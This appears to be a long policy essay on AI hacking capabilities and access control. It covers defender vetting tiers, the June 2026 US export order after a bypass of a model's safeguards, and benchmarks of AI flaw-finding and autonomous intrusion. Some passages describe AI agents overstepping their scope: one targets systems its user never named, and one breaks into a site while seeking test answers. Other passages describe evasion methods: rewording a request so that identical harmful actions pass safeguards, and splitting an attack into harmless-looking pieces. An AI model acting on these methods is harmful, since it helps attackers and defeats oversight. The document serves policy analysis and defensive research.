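Investigating a break-in is defensive work, and both companies now assign it to their lower tiers. But a responder has to show the model the attacker's commands and programs. As in the "fix this code" problem, a filter then receives much the same text whether the user is studying an attack or preparing one.

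Vetted access would solve this problem only for organisations that apply before they need access. A quick decision on a Defense Access application takes two days, and an attacker who is already inside can do a lot of damage in that time. Even after approval, an administrator must assign the access to particular staff on most business accounts. A clinic that has never heard of either programme will not have applied by the time it is attacked.

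The emergency shows that a model's refusal can harm people, but one case does not show that restrictions do more harm than good overall. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of the incident so that it stays more reliably within the systems its user has named. This training may prevent another such break-in, but it does not help victims whose model refuses to assist them.

### Judging a request by its content

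Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at Irregular, propose that models give less weight to what users say about their purpose. They wrote a request to search a company's cloud storage for files with names suggesting passwords, download them and delete the activity logs. Three leading models refused the request when it had one introduction and carried it out when it had another, though the requested actions were identical.

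Under their proposal, a policy would rate each request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the model would perform;
- how much harm the attack could do;
- how much expertise the answer contains;
- how far it would improve the user's defences;
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing.

The first three factors help estimate what an attacker would gain. An answer helps an attacker more if it makes a harmful attack much more likely to succeed, and less if a beginner could have managed without it. The last two factors help estimate what defenders would lose from a refusal. A strict company might allow only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, while a more permissive one could weigh all five factors.

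In two of the proposal's examples, one user asks how to make a script start automatically on a Windows computer, and another asks how to do the same on a Cisco network device. Standard lists of attack techniques put both in the same category, but the proposal would let a company answer the Windows question and refuse the Cisco one. Windows administrators do this all the time, and antivirus software will probably catch abuse. Doing it on a Cisco device is rarer, takes more skill and is harder to detect.

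A rule based only on the content of a request cannot take into account whether the target, such as a clinic, has agreed to a security test. It therefore treats a penetration tester and an attacker the same way, which will be wrong for one of them.

Ignoring stated intent altogether also wastes some information. An admission of criminal purpose is stronger evidence than a claim to be a tester, because anyone can claim to be a tester but honest users have little reason to invent a criminal purpose. Anthropic's ban on requests with a stated malicious purpose is therefore sensible, although it will catch only criminals careless enough to state their purpose.

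Linder and colleagues acknowledge two practical problems with their ratings. Human experts assigned them and sometimes disagreed, so a working system would need software to do the rating. An attacker can also divide a job into harmless-looking pieces, as happened in GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Rating each request separately misses the pattern, so the maker also has to examine whole conversations and accounts. Linder and colleagues suggest combining the ratings with identity checks, which is close to what the two companies' tiers already do.

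### How many defenders to let in

Giving defenders more access than attackers is called differential access, and it has roughly three degrees. A model's maker can promote access to low-risk abilities by opening the model to everyone and helping defenders adopt it. The maker can manage access to riskier abilities by checking users and limiting what each may do. It can deny access to the most dangerous abilities by default and choose a handful of exceptions. Glasswing began close to the third degree, and the October tiers are mostly the second.

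Deciding which applicants get access gives AI companies a good deal of power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also compete on access to models. Even a start-up with very good staff may lose customers to an approved rival while it waits for access.

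Safety also conflicts with need, because the organisations that can best protect a dangerous model are large and already well defended. A clinic with no security staff badly needs help but would struggle to protect an account with reduced refusals. One solution is to give the clinic the model's results instead of access to the model. Anthropic's OSS Scanner does this for open-source projects, which can sign up for free regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models. An approved testing firm can do the same for clients that can afford to hire it.

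Baloo advises security chiefs to assume that their adversaries also have capable models. If she is right, developers should loosen their restrictions as comparable models spread, because the restrictions will then hinder only the people who obey them. Anthropic gave access to about 50 chosen organisations in April and opened applications in October. A small testing firm that applied for Red Team Access in early December could still expect to wait more than two weeks.

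## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

AI companies normally decide whom to vet and what approved users may do. For nearly three weeks in June 2026, the US government took those decisions away from Anthropic by treating access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as an export.

### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive discussed the finding with the White House by phone.

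Officials called Anthropic on Friday 12 June, and the two sides disagree about what happened next. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source familiar with the calls says the company dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic says that officials gave no details and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

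At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The rule applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding but said the company would comply.

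Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, let a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 resumed the next day.

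According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic accepted three conditions. It would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists further promises, including earlier government access to new models and computing power for government research. Anthropic also worked with officials on a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stops harmless coding requests more often and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

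### The powers Lutnick cited

An exporter usually checks a published list to see whether a product needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, privately telling it that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global (2026)). The bureau had previously used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

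Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

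Lutnick applied these powers to all foreigners worldwide. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not specify the military-intelligence use that concerned him. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that the models' reported capabilities give the risk some factual basis, but finds no precedent for a worldwide rule on those grounds.

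### What was the export?

Suppose a security worker in Germany asks Fable 5 to repair the clinics' booking program. Her request goes to a server in the United States, the model runs there, and she gets text back. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, never leave the server. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might be trying to control:

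| Possible export | Argument for controlling it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | They are the technology itself | Users never receive them, so the control would reach only foreign staff at Anthropic |
| The model's answers | Some could contain information needed to build or use attack software | Lutnick's letter named the models, not any kind of answer |
| Access to the model | Controlling it would justify cutting off all foreign users | The bureau had long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |

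The order depended mainly on the third theory. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access, but the bill had not become law. Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that the bureau lacked the power, though legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

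The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing models to ordinary software. The rule on deemed exports does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same logic, the risk of distillation should not bring access to a model under the rule.

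These arguments make the order look weak, at least as it applied to ordinary users. But the law was unsettled, and Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, thought the order had at least a plausible legal framework.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It depended on Fable 5, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It sued the government in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that competitors would get ahead while it waited.

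Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, and that Fable 5 counts as "informational material", which American sanctions law protects from control.

The department lifted the controls a week later, while the case was still pending, so Legion got its access back without a ruling. The bureau's theory of remote access was therefore still untested when other AI companies were deciding how far to cooperate. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) advises businesses in Anthropic's position to consider negotiating, since it may be faster than suing. This is sensible for each company, but if they all do it, no court will decide whether the government has this power.

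### How dangerous was the bypass?

The administration and Anthropic gave incompatible accounts of the bypass. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access Mythos 5's full hacking abilities.

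Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. It repeated the tests on other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an exploit, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same.

Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government has published no evidence against it. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request, described it much as Anthropic did. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own testing centre also judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, which he did not describe in detail.

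A better argument for the order does not depend on this particular bypass. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model behind safeguards, and the company expects someone to eventually find a broad bypass of such safeguards. Three days after the release, officials knew of a partial bypass and could not rule out a worse one. A short suspension for testing would have been defensible on those grounds.

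Suspending Fable 5 alone would have been enough, but the order also took Mythos 5 away from foreign testers and from the vetted partners who were using it to repair important software. Britain's AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when it lost access.

Some critics doubted that security was the real motive. Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Senator Mark Warner asked whether the order reflected "objective national security concerns or something else", according to CyberScoop. The administration's hostility to Anthropic is well documented, but it is not proof of why Lutnick sent the letter.

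### The security leaders' objections

On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, published an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director. About 100 people had signed it by the next day, including employees of Google, Nvidia and Adobe. The signatories wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws and writing exploits but "not uniquely good", and that defenders needed the best tools because foreign models were improving quickly.

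Their claim holds for the behaviour that Amazon reported. It is less convincing for Mythos 5 without safeguards, which Anthropic describes as better than any rival. Kahn also notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated networks that the British institute uses to test hacking ability. Most of the signatories had not read Amazon's paper, so they could not judge how much the bypass exposed.

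Moussouris had read it, and she objects more specifically that the flagged prompts were ordinary requests for repairs and that blocking them makes a model worse at fixing software. Kahn notes that an attacker could use the same requests to look for flaws. Moussouris accepts that risk because she thinks defenders gain more from this ability than attackers do, though neither she nor the government has measured the gains.

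She was right about the consequences for Fable 5. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she quotes Anthropic's admission that the new filter flags more harmless work during routine coding and debugging. She adds that every American AI company now has a reason to over-block, to avoid becoming the next target. Anthropic has not said how many more requests it blocks, so it is unclear how much the filter hinders users.

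### Is this the encryption fight again?

Peter Swire, who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, compares the order to the encryption rules of the 1990s, which also separated what Americans could use at home from what they could share abroad. He told Scientific American that American banks depend on banks elsewhere, so denying allies good defensive tools leaves the United States less safe.

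The comparison is strongest on nationality. Defenders work with foreign colleagues, clients and suppliers every day. The order stopped some of Legion's staff from working, even though Legion is an American company. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights could even keep Anthropic's foreign researchers from repairing the safeguards that worried the government.

Another similarity is the availability of foreign substitutes. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that strict controls push buyers towards products from other countries, even inferior ones. Attackers could immediately use Kimi K2.7 for the work described in Amazon's report. Nobody abroad offered a model equal to Mythos 5, but very few attackers can have had access to it in the first place.

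The largest difference from encryption software is that Fable 5 is a service. Once a strong encryption program was on a foreign server, American officials could not remove it. Anthropic cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 within hours. The order therefore ended foreign access, which the encryption rules could not do, but it also ended access for Americans. Swire suspects that officials meant to cut off Americans too, and used export law because it was the tool they had. The letter of 26 June fits his suspicion because it granted access based on where people worked, regardless of their nationality.

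The after-effects may also differ. Programmers had to remove weak export encryption from one program after another, whereas Anthropic can loosen a filter on its own servers for all users at once. But it has less reason to do so as long as the Commerce Department can reimpose the order.

A second order might work more like the export controls of the 1990s. During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer presumes was an effort to comply. If the company can tell Americans from foreigners next time, it could keep the model running for Americans while cutting off their foreign colleagues.

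### A voluntary review backed by export controls

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a gentler process. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it works as follows:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
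3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The agencies had until 1 August to design this framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define the threshold for a covered model, that companies can decline to take part, and that government systems full of details about powerful models would attract spies.

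The executive order also says that its section on AI models does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing one. The Commerce Department can still require a licence under export law, as it did with Anthropic. Fox Business reports that officials had told the company its release would be the first test of the new policy. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal".

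In July, Kessler testified that the executive order was the current framework and that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not comply. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller change, in which the bureau could publish a temporary control that states which technical abilities require a licence. A developer could then test its model against the threshold before release.

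In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, which Moussouris describes as a way to coordinate scanning, confirm findings and decide what to fix first. The executive order that called for the clearinghouse also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to defensive AI tools. These organisations have few security staff, and they have the most to lose if another export order cuts off access to those tools.

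## Whether AI models can do what earlier tools could not

Lutnick's order treated two AI models as a greater danger than Metasploit, whose free version remained available to everyone. Critics of the order often say that models only speed up what security tools have done since the 1990s. Happe and colleagues, some of whom build hacking agents, disagree. They argue that people could roughly predict what an older tool would do, what it could damage and who could use it, but that all three are uncertain with an AI agent.

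### Behaviour, impact and users

An administrator who runs nmap twice against a clinic's server will normally get the same list of open ports both times. An AI agent given the same instruction twice may try two different attacks, and the reason it gives for a step may be made up afterwards. This makes agents hard to check before use and accidents hard to explain.

The damage Metasploit can do depends mostly on the exploit and the address its user selects. An agent instead gets a goal, such as reaching patient records, and chooses how to pursue it. It may also target systems its user never intended. A web page can contain instructions for any agent reading it to attack a different site, and the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was looking for the answers to a test.

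An agent can also gain many abilities at once after its release, when its user connects it to a newer model, whereas Metasploit gains each ability when someone writes a module for it. Happe and Cito's agent, Cochise, became 16 to 25 times as successful with the models released around November 2025.

A beginner has to rely on exploits written by other people when using Metasploit, but can ask an AI agent to write a new one.

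Happe and colleagues accept that each kind of openness has a precedent:

| | What it will do | What it can damage | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer | Open: it may find anything | Nothing until someone works on its results | People with the equipment and the skill to read crashes |
| Nessus in a power plant | Fixed | Open: a scan can upset fragile machines | The few people with access |
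| Metasploit | Fixed set of exploits | The target its user picks | Almost anyone |
| AI agent | Open | Open | Almost anyone |

Their argument is about the last row, the agent, which has no limit in any column. With earlier tools, a limit in one column made up for the lack of one in another. For example, it mattered less that a fuzzer might find anything, because its results were harmless by themselves.

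Computer worms are almost a counterexample, because their creators lose control over which machines they reach and anyone can release a copy. They fall short because a worm only repeats the few attacks its creator gave it.

The weakness of the argument is that an unpredictable agent poses little threat if it cannot break into any system. The case for new rules therefore depends on how well agents can find flaws, exploit them and move through a network.

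### Finding flaws nobody knew about

The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues report from their tests of Mythos Preview was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD keeps track of which parts of a data transfer have arrived. One check looked at where a newly acknowledged stretch of data ended but not where it began, which was harmless by itself. A second piece of code would crash the machine if the stretch's starting number was both below one position and above a later one.

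No ordinary number can meet both conditions at once, but OpenBSD compared the numbers by subtracting them, which gives the wrong answer when they are about two billion apart. Because of the missing check, an attacker could send a starting number that far off, meet both conditions and crash the machine from anywhere on the internet.

Fuzzers had already found plenty of unknown flaws by then, so the question is whether models find flaws that fuzzers miss. FFmpeg, a program that many video services depend on, is a good test because researchers have fuzzed it for years. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in it that appears only when a single video frame has 65,536 slices. Real frames have a handful, and a fuzzer's random changes to a video file will hardly ever produce that many. The flaw was not very serious, and Carlini and colleagues doubt it would be easy to exploit.

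AI models differ more from earlier tools in their ability to find mistakes that cause no crash. A fuzzer would probably never find the upload flaw in the clinics' booking program, because nothing crashes when someone uploads the wrong kind of file. The tester has to know what the program is for to recognize the problem. Mythos Preview found many flaws of this type, including ways to log in without a password. A web scanner can also look for some of them, but only the types that someone has programmed it to test for.

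Human experts could always do this work, though slowly. In *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, Nicholas Carlini says he had never found a remotely exploitable flaw of one difficult type in Linux before using a model, and that he has now found several.

AI models quickly came to need less human guidance to find software flaws. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) describes how the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux's file-sharing code. Heelan picked out part of the code, told the model what type of flaw to look for and ran the same request 100 times. The model found the flaw in eight of those runs. Mythos Preview later needed only a program and a paragraph of instructions.

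Anthropic's total of several thousand serious flaws from the first weeks of testing is less certain than these examples, because the company extrapolated it from 198 reports that contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of those reports.

### Turning flaws into exploits

Cheaper models could already find flaws fairly well. The larger advance in 2026 was in writing exploits. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs programs from web pages, and Mozilla had patched them. Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 and a later model, Mythos Preview, to exploit these flaws. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and partly succeeded 29 more times.

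The Firefox test was easier than a real attack because it left out the sandbox, a barrier that keeps a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. In a separate test on about 1,000 open-source projects, the testers graded each crash from 1 (a simple crash) to 5 (full control of what the program does next). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

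After several thousand scans of Linux, the model could not remotely exploit any of the flaws it found, because Linux has several layers of defence. It succeeded only when it already had a user account on the machine. It then gained full control nearly a dozen times by combining two to four flaws.

In November OpenAI did the same kind of work on a much larger scale. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system in which groups of agents search the Linux code, check each suspected flaw, try to exploit it and write a patch. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), the system identified 1,724 flaws and exploited 948 of them to gain full control. It used at least ten techniques that nobody had described before. This goes beyond what Anthropic reported in April, when Carlini and his colleagues wrote that its model combined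 well-known techniques in new ways, as most human exploit writers do.

Fadilpašić (2026) notes in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* that people were already discussing a third of these flaws in public, so not all of them were new discoveries. All of them are also local flaws. In the clinic example, an intruder who had used the upload flaw would be running programs under the web server's limited account, and one of these exploits would give him the whole machine, but he could not have used it to break in.

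It is also unclear how many of the flaws remain unpatched. Johnson writes that the owners had patched everything OpenAI reported. But OpenAI wrote the day before that maintainers "are moving quickly to patch" the Linux flaws, which suggests they had not finished.

### Working through a network alone

An exploit gets an intruder into one machine. In the exercise with Cobalt Strike, a person then had to decide which passwords to collect and where to go next. Metasploit could automate part of an attack, and for some years it had a command that launched every matching exploit at a list of machines. But Metasploit could not work out a new approach when an attempt failed.

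Britain's AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. One of these networks, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences and takes an attacker 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and the later GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 of 10.

The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, using routes the institute had not intended. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2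 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The test was in some ways easier than a real break-in. No security staff were watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still took the result seriously enough to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now.

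Results on real products are less lopsided. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on actual software and hardware in which nobody had planted flaws or laid out a route:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels evidently don't measure how hard a challenge is for a model. The bottom row is the best evidence that top human specialists still outperform models, although scores in the other rows rose so much between two models that this advantage may not last.

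Experts did not expect this. Happe quotes a 2021 review, based partly on a survey of people in universities, companies and government. The review described programs able to deal independently with something as varied as an organisation's network as unlikely in the near future. These experts underestimated AI, whereas Donn Parker had overestimated SATAN. People who cite the panic of 1995 as a reason to discount warnings about AI tend to leave out such underestimates.

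### What a beginner can do with a model

There is less evidence about beginners. Carlini and colleagues say that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way to run code on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working exploit by the next morning.

No Metasploit user could have done that with a flaw nobody had recorded, so the story describes something new. But it is an anecdote from the company that made the model. The account omits how many engineers tried this and how often they failed. Engineers at an AI company also know how to program and instruct a model, unlike most beginners.

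A proper experiment would randomly give half of a group of beginners the model and the other half a search engine and Metasploit. Both groups would attack the same test network, and the researchers would compare how many people got in and how long they took. The comparison group matters because free tools already help beginners a good deal. If 30% of the people with Metasploit get in and 40% of the people with the model do, the model has added 10 percentage points, not 40.

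Models also help people who are already skilled at hacking. In the same tests, Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. If skilled gangs cause most of the harm from hacking, speeding up their work could matter more than enabling beginners.

Happe and colleagues worry that people who skip the usual training will also miss the ethics taught with it. This is a reasonable concern about careless testers, who may damage a client's systems because they can't judge what the agent is doing. It matters less for criminals, since people could already buy NanoCore to spy through webcams without any training in ethics.

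### Attacks that AI models carried out

Until the middle of 2025, attackers mostly used models as assistants. Happe reviewed misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found attackers using models to look up information, fix malware and write phishing messages. They worked faster but did not attack in new ways.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign it calls GTG-1002. By its account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. The model did 80–90% of the work, and people made only a handful of decisions in each attack. The model relied mainly on ordinary, publicly available security testing tools, and it made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

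By the following summer, criminals were doing this too. JadePuffer came to light in July 2026, and Happe and colleagues call it the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely. Around the same time, someone used a freely available agent to break into Thailand's finance ministry. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says suspected Chinese attackers had reportedly used autonomous systems against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August.

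Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells security services, and Anthropic was describing its own product, so both may be inclined to make the attacks sound impressive. A first documented case is also weak evidence of how common such attacks are, since victims often cannot tell whether a person or a program carried out the attack. But together the cases are enough to show that autonomous attacks also happen outside laboratories.

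GTG-1002 is also a reason to worry less about zero-days. The attackers had one of the best models of the time and used it to run tools that any tester could download. The attack differed from earlier ones in needing so few human operators.

### The case for continuity

This fits what Justin Elze of the security company TrustedSec wrote ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Elze does not deny that the model is very good at finding flaws, but he objects that hardly any organisation gets hacked through newly discovered ones. Attackers buy stolen passwords, send phishing messages, or use an old flaw that the victim knew about and had not fixed. They need only one route that works, and most networks already have several.

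He also thinks the number of flaws is the wrong thing to count. Software has always contained far more flaws than anyone could use. A flaw matters only if an attacker can reach it and would gain enough to justify the effort, and many flaws require the attacker to already be inside the system. Most of the 948 Linux flaws would probably never have mattered to a clinic. Kenna's figures on how few flaws attackers use support this view.

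Elze points to a different history from the usual one about nmap. Criminals could once cheaply rent "exploit kits" such as Blackhole, which attacked anyone who visited a web page using an outdated browser. Renters did not need to understand the exploits, so unskilled people had cheap, powerful attacks before AI. The kits faded mainly because browser makers removed Java, Flash and similar add-ons that the exploits depended on. Similarly, thefts of card data from shop tills declined once chip cards and better encryption made the data less useful. He expects something similar to happen with AI.

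The examples support his claim that defenders adapt, but not the claim that the harm never came. Target, Home Depot and other large retailers lost enormous amounts of customer data before the payment system changed. If anyone could have designed a restriction that delayed those attacks until the new cards arrived, it might have been well worth having.

His point about known routes is a weaker reason to discount agents than to discount zero-days. An agent can also use stolen passwords and old flaws, and can do so at many organisations at once. The more widely ordinary methods work, the more an attacker gains from a program that applies them without supervision.

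Elze partly accepts this. He writes that the industry has been "leaning on inefficiency more than it wants to admit". Many networks survive because attackers have too little time to look at them, and many flaws stay unused because exploiting them is tedious. Carlini and colleagues similarly predict that software defences that only make an attack laborious may become much weaker, because a model can continue tedious work that a person would abandon. Defences that create a hard barrier should keep working.

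### Do smaller models find the same flaws?

Another objection to treating Mythos Preview as special is that weaker models can do much of the same work. The security company Aisle gave small open-weight models pieces of code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised, and the models identified several of the flaws. If these results are representative, withholding the strongest models from the public does little to hide such flaws.

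But someone who hands a model the faulty piece of code has already done the searching. A large program may have 10,000 pieces of code to check. If a small model spots the faulty one but also wrongly flags 5% of the others, its user has about 500 false reports to go through. Mythos Preview reduced that burden by testing suspected flaws on the running program.

Anthropic's own comparisons suggest that whether AI models can do what earlier tools could not depends on the task. Opus 4.6, which was generally available, found serious flaws nearly everywhere the company looked. An independent research firm also got it to exploit a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only with a person guiding it. Mythos Preview found and exploited the same flaw with no help after the first request. In April 2026, limiting access to the best model did not keep attackers from finding flaws with AI,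 but it probably kept most of them from getting finished exploits without expert help.

### When a cheaper attack calls for a different policy

Most of these differences are ones of degree. Fuzzers already found unknown flaws, and exploit kits already served unskilled criminals. The ability to carry out a whole intrusion on an unfamiliar network is the most likely to be a difference in kind, because no earlier tool had it. But skilled people have always been able to do everything an agent does, so an agent differs from a hired hacker mainly in being cheaper.

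How much cheaper is partly known:

| Work | Computing cost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 searches of OpenBSD, with several dozen findings | Under $20,000 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Several hundred searches of FFmpeg, with several findings | About $10,000 | Carlini and colleagues |
| One complex Linux exploit, built from known flaws | Under $2,000 | Carlini and colleagues |
| 948 Linux exploits | $1.2 million | OpenAI |
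| Fastest break-in on Zero Energy | About $50 | Thesis9 |

*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the Linux total works out to roughly $1,280 per flaw. These sums exclude the cost of the staff who built the systems and checked the results. The search that found the OpenBSD crash cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which of the thousand searches would find it.

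A lower price matters only when it changes somebody's decision about an attack. In the calculation from Arora and colleagues, the attacker's decision changes when the exploit costs less than the attack would earn. In the earlier example, an attacker stood to make $3,900 from a flaw but left it alone because writing the exploit would cost $20,000. Cutting that cost by $15,000, to $5,000, would not change the decision, but if a model cut it by another $3,000, to $2,000, the attack would make a profit.

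The same is true of labour after the break-in. Suppose a skilled intruder's time costs $3,000 per network, and a gang can expect an average of $1,000 from a small clinic, allowing for the many that refuse to pay. The gang will not attack clinics. If an AI agent does the work for $50, every clinic with a weak password becomes worth attacking. The comparison with Metasploit is least reassuring here, because Metasploit made the exploit free but a person still had to spend hours inside each victim's network, which limited the number of victims.

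Speed has a similar threshold. A clinic that takes 20 days to install a patch is safe if attackers need 60 days to write an exploit, or even 30, but it is exposed if they need only ten. Further speed then makes less and less difference, because the clinic is already exposed for most of the time it takes to patch. Saxe's view that attackers could already get into most networks implies that many organisations passed this threshold long ago. Restricting models would bring them little benefit.

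Defenders also have limited time to review reports of flaws. The curl project used to pay people who reported flaws, and about 15% of the reports were valid. In 2025 it received a flood of AI-written reports, and the valid share fell to 5%. A model could write a false report in seconds, but a person needed hours to check it. Curl had received worthless reports before, but there were now so many that a sensible payment policy became unworkable, and the project ended it in early 2026. The reports have since become much better, and maintainers now have hours of work every day dealing with real flaws.

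Lower prices can also change a defender's decision. A company that makes booking software might pay $2,000 for a model to search its code, even if it would never have paid $20,000 for a security review. Such a search should find mistakes like the upload flaw, and the company could then fix the flaw before any clinic installed the program. Clinics that already run the program benefit only if the patch reaches them before an attacker exploits the flaw.

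## Whether access to an AI model can be controlled better than access to a program

Nmap is a file, and anyone who downloaded it in 1997 can still run that copy, alter it or pass it on. If Fyodor had regretted publishing it, he could have removed it from his own website but not from anyone else's computer.

A closed AI model stays on its maker's computers, so the maker can check users, watch what they do, refuse requests and withdraw the model after releasing it. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone within hours, which nobody could have done with Metasploit because its users run their own copies.

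### Structured access

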